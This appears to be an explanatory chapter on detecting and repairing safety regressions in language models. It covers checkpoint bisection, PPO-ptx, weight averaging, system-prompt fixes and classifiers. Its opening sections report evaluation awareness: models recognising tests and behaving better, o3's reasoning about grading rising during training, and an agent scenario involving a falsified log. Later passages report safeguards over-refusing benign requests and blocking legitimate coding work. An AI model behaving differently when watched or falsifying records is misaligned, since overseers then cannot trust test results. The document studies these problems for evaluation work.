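Test results can be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves better as a result. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports direct evidence of this from Anthropic. In one set of tests, Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the model's internal representations of fake or suspicious situations, it mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

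Testing on real conversations helps because they lack the usual signs of a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The table shows the share GPT-5.2 called evaluations and how often the model that wrote the replies had reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored.

| Source of the transcripts | Called an evaluation | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
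|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29% |

The model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". The first column measures what the model can detect when asked, and the second comes closer to measuring what it detects unprompted.

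OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about grading and oversight "metagaming". Training can increase it unintentionally. Over one part of o3's reinforcement learning, the share of alignment tests in which the model said that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that part of training contained no alignment tests. Later safety training seemed to reverse the trend in one scenario, where an agent can falsify a log. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about grading and oversight.

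Replayed conversations may also be getting easier for models to recognize as tests. On the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time and Sol's 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. Excluding tasks where either model showed awareness barely changed the result, and Astra still took about 57% fewer seriously unwanted actions. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model could have been aware of the test without saying so in its reasoning.

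The problem is worse on purpose-built tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. In November, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that the next version showed even more signs of evaluation awareness.

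### Attacks too rare to sample

A sample of ordinary conversations contains few examples of rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect Deployment Simulation, at the scale of its experiments, to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of a million. This hardly matters if the failure is a wrong date, but even one response containing working instructions for a biological weapon may be unacceptable.

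Past frequency is also a poor guide to deliberate attacks. An attack nobody has tried yet gets a forecast of zero even if it always works, and it can become common within days of someone publishing it. The attacks in old conversations were aimed at the old model, and because the simulation replaces only one reply, the attacker can't respond to what the candidate says. The ChatGPT study also excluded the API, which attackers can use to automate their attempts.

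Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and then correcting for it. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and only in those about one sensitive subject, which makes up one conversation in 1,000. The failure rate within that subject is then one in 10,000. Replaying 100,000 of those conversations would produce about ten failures, and dividing the measured rate by 1,000 would give the rate for all traffic.

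The correction works only if the team knows which conversations are risky and has enough of them. It can't help with a danger created by a new tool that no earlier user had. To test for that danger, people or attacking models have to write the prompts.

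## What can be done once a regression is found?

A team that finds a regression needs to know its cause before choosing a fix. A rise in refusals, for example, may come from new safety data, a reward model that favours caution or a software fault, and each needs a different fix.

### Finding the cause

The team first checks that the regression is real by testing both versions on new prompts with the same grader and settings, and by reading some of the responses. *Llama 2* (2023) describes an inexpensive extra check. Meta used both the new model and its predecessor to generate responses for the next round of labeling, so labelers also compared the two models on new prompts.

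The next step is to find the first checkpoint that fails. Bisection does this by repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint in the range and discarding half the range. If a run saved 16 checkpoints, and the starting model passes but checkpoint 16 fails, any of the 16 could be the first to fail.

| Checkpoint tested | Result | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Pass | 9 to 16 |
| 12 | Fail | 9 to 12 |
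| 10 | Pass | 11 and 12 |
| 11 | Fail | 11 |

Four tests show that the damage happened between checkpoints 10 and 11. Testing the checkpoints in order would have taken 11 tests here and 15 in the worst case.

Bisection assumes that the failure persists once it appears. Suppose checkpoints 5 and 6 had also failed, but later updates had undone the damage by checkpoint 7. Checkpoint 8 would still pass, so the team would discard everything before it, and the search would again end at 11. Bisection always ends at a checkpoint that fails just after one that passes, but it may not be the first such checkpoint. A small test on all 16 checkpoints would probably reveal the earlier failure. It would also reveal a gradual decline, in which no single checkpoint is responsible.

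Each test also has to be reliable, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each test has a 10% chance of being wrong, all four are right only 66% of the time. Suppose the failure rate jumps from 2% to 10%. If each checkpoint is tested on 200 independent prompts and passes with 11 or fewer failures, each test is wrong at most about 2% of the time, so all four are right at least 92% of the time.

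The team then looks for anything that changed between checkpoints 10 and 11, such as the data, the reward model or a training setting. It repeats the training from checkpoint 10 to 11, undoing one change at a time. The results below are invented.

| Change undone | Failure rate at checkpoint 11 |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| New reward model | 3% |
| New preference data | 9% |
| Higher learning rate | 10% |

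The reward model is the likely cause. The failure came back in an unchanged rerun (first row). If it hadn't, chance or a temporary fault would have been a better explanation.

Undoing changes one at a time fails if either of two changes is enough to cause the problem, because the other remains, and adding changes one at a time fails if the problem requires two of them together. Three changes have eight combinations, so a team can try them all if the stretch of training is short.

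### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an earlier checkpoint | Goes back to before the failure | Loses later improvements |
| Raise β | Holds the policy closer to the reference policy | A new run, with less improvement |
| Repair the reward | Stops rewarding the failure | New labels and a new run |
| Mix in earlier or safety data | Trains the lost behaviour alongside the new one | Suitable data and longer training |
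| Average the weights | Moves the parameters part of the way back | Loses some improvements, and each mixture needs testing |
| Change the system prompt | Gives the model instructions when it runs | Protects only products that use the prompt |
| Add a classifier | Blocks or redirects risky requests | Also blocks some legitimate requests |

Choosing an earlier checkpoint is the quickest remedy because it needs no training. It works well when the failure appeared late and little else improved afterwards. OpenAI did this after release when it rolled back GPT-4o. Meta planned for it when training Llama 2, using results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop the reinforcement learning stage, which ran for 200 to 400 iterations.

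Raising β, by hand or with an automatic controller, limits both wanted and unwanted changes. A more selective penalty can work better. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, a strong penalty on only the first five tokens preserved most refusals with little loss of performance on the new task.

Repairing the reward is the natural choice when the policy has learned exactly what the reward model rewarded. Meta found that a single reward model might not perform well on both helpfulness and safety, so it trained one for each. During reinforcement learning, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe responses, so a repaired reward can still miss many of the failures it is meant to penalize.

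### InstructGPT's lost abilities

InstructGPT, from 2022, is the original example of mixing in data to reduce regressions, and it also tested whether a larger β would have the same effect. Ouyang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with PPO-ptx, which adds updates on pretraining text. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO-ptx |
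|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading comprehension with reasoning) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

PPO-ptx recovered the whole loss on SQuAD v2 and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. The HellaSwag score had already fallen by 5 points after supervised training, and PPO didn't lower it further, so diagnosis should include the stages before preference tuning.

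How a test is run also affects the diagnosis. Without worked examples, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after supervised training and to 13.1 with PPO. PPO-ptx raised it only to 15.2.

The PPO-ptx objective adds one term to the usual two:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(z)]

Here z is a passage of pretraining text, and γ sets the weight of the new term. The term rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well, including text that has little to do with the preference data. A γ of 27.8 worked well for all three model sizes.

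Raising β did not work as a substitute. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team tried values up to 2.0, which is 100 times the default, with the pretrained model as the reference policy. Scores on SQuAD v2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell significantly. This is probably because the penalty applied only to responses to the training prompts. It could keep the policy close to the reference on those prompts without protecting the abilities needed for other tasks, whereas pretraining text exercised a much wider range of abilities.

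Mixing in pretraining text, in the amount the team chose, doubled the training time and didn't prevent regressions indefinitely. When the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuAD v2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. Data mixing therefore doesn't remove the need to choose a good checkpoint.

### Llama 2's rhymes

Llama 2 lost an ability between tuning rounds in 2023. In the first rounds, Meta fine-tuned the model on best-of-n responses from its latest version, a method called rejection sampling.

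Up to the third version, each training round used only responses from the previous version. The third version was better overall but struggled more than its predecessors to write rhyming lines in poems. This method makes such a loss hard to reverse because a version that rarely rhymes well adds few good rhymes to the next version's training data, even if an earlier version produced many.

Meta responded by adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. These responses already existed, so this took little work compared with collecting new ones. Meta reports that performance improved considerably and that the earlier problems went away, but gives no figures. It had found the problem by reading poems, and a regression suite without a rhyming test would not have detected it.

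### On-policy training and weight averaging

On-policy training, which uses the model's own current responses, seems to reduce forgetting but doesn't prevent it. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in 2025 experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, but Luo and colleagues still found substantial forgetting in 2026. A KL penalty didn't stop it, which agrees with the InstructGPT result.

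Recent evidence also supports mixing in safety data. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, mostly resisted a class of attack that had nearly always worked on GPT-5.1. Since the two models differ in other ways, the training data may not explain the whole improvement.

Weight averaging needs no further training. The team takes the parameters from before and after tuning and combines them:

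w = (1 − a) · w_before + a · w_after

Setting a to 0 gives the old model, and setting it to 1 gives the new one. Intermediate values are useful if the abilities don't change in proportion to the parameters. For example, a model halfway between the two might keep 80% of the gain from tuning while recovering 70% of the lost ability. This isn't guaranteed, so the team has to test several values of a.

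*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that averaging the model's weights from before and after tuning gave a better trade-off between reward and retained abilities than the other methods it compared. Averaging also avoids the second training run used for those methods, which fine-tuned the starting model on the best of 32 responses collected during the first run. The study measured losses on ordinary language tasks, so it is only indirect evidence that averaging would restore a lost safeguard. Averaging can also bring back weaknesses that tuning had removed.

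### Releasing a model with a known regression

A developer can also leave the model as it is and reduce the problem with measures outside the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports a regression in long conversations about suicide and self-harm when the models ran without a system prompt. The table gives the share of conversations that each model handled appropriately, including later results for Fable 5.1.

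| Model | No system prompt | With the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 70% (± 13) | Not available there |
| Fable 5, June | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Fable 5.1, September | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

The scores alone don't establish the regression, because the 12-point gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 has a margin of error of about 19 points if the errors are independent. The case is stronger because Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and found the new model slightly weaker overall. It more often suggested substitute behaviours for self-harm, a clinically contested practice, and more often introduced a diagnosis the user hadn't mentioned. However, it responded better to expressions of hopelessness.

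Before release, Anthropic changed the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer website. The change reduced the substitute suggestions and diagnostic labels, and partly reduced responses that validated avoiding professional help. It had less effect on responses that described self-harm as an effective way of coping. Anthropic described a fix in training only as "a consideration for future model releases".

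By September, Fable 5.1 made fewer substitute suggestions even without the prompt, but it still sometimes implied that self-harm was a useful way of coping. Anthropic notes that the responses containing these statements always discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. The company changed the system prompt again, which partly fixed the problem.

The fix protects people who use claude.ai. People who use the same model through another company's app aren't protected unless that company adds its own safeguards, and they may not know which model the app uses. Anthropic encourages these developers to apply comparable safeguards. The same gap affects simple facts. According to the June card, the model may still direct people with eating disorders to a discontinued helpline, an error that the claude.ai prompt corrects. A release rule should therefore apply separately to each version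 people will use, with and without the prompt.

Outside reviewers disagree about how serious such regressions are. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticizes Anthropic for reporting safety regressions, including the one on self-harm, quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic did publish the scores and use the word "regression", so the complaint is about prominence. thezvi, who reviewed Fable 5.2, thought it odd that Anthropic had let some safeguard scores slip, but wasn't worried because most were still very high.

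### When a repair causes the next regression

A repair changes more than the behaviour it targets. Training on new data changes parameters that other tasks also use, and a system prompt affects every conversation in the product. A classifier can't always distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones.

InstructGPT's remedy, PPO-ptx, recovered reading abilities but reduced truthfulness compared with PPO. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the smallest GPT-3 model gave truthful answers 31.2% of the time in the standard format. PPO raised this to 54.6%, but PPO-ptx scored only 29.7%, losing the whole gain. The largest model lost much less, going from 75.5% with PPO to 71.2% with PPO-ptx. A team that reran only the reading tests would have missed the problem.

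System prompts can have similar effects. The claude.ai prompt raised Fable 5's refusal rate on benign questions about suicide and self-harm from zero to 0.45%, a small drawback given the improvement in long conversations. But the older Sonnet 4.6 handled 92% of long conversations about child safety appropriately without the prompt and 85% with it, a gap larger than the margins of error.

Developers can improve a classifier after release without retraining the main model. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension under US export controls, Anthropic had added a classifier to block sensitive requests, and the company warned that it might also flag legitimate coding tasks. The classifier caused complaints. According to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, the benchmarking group BridgeMind reran its tests and found that the model's debugging score had fallen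 from 86.2 to 25.9. The group blamed the classifier for sending too many tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic considered the safeguards equally robust.

The team should treat a repaired model as a new candidate and rerun the full suite, including over-refusal and ability tests. It should compare the candidate with both the model that had the regression and the last good one, and test the repaired behaviour on new prompts.

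Even ordinary releases often improve on the previous model in some areas and get worse in others. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but those about surveillance and influence operations worse.
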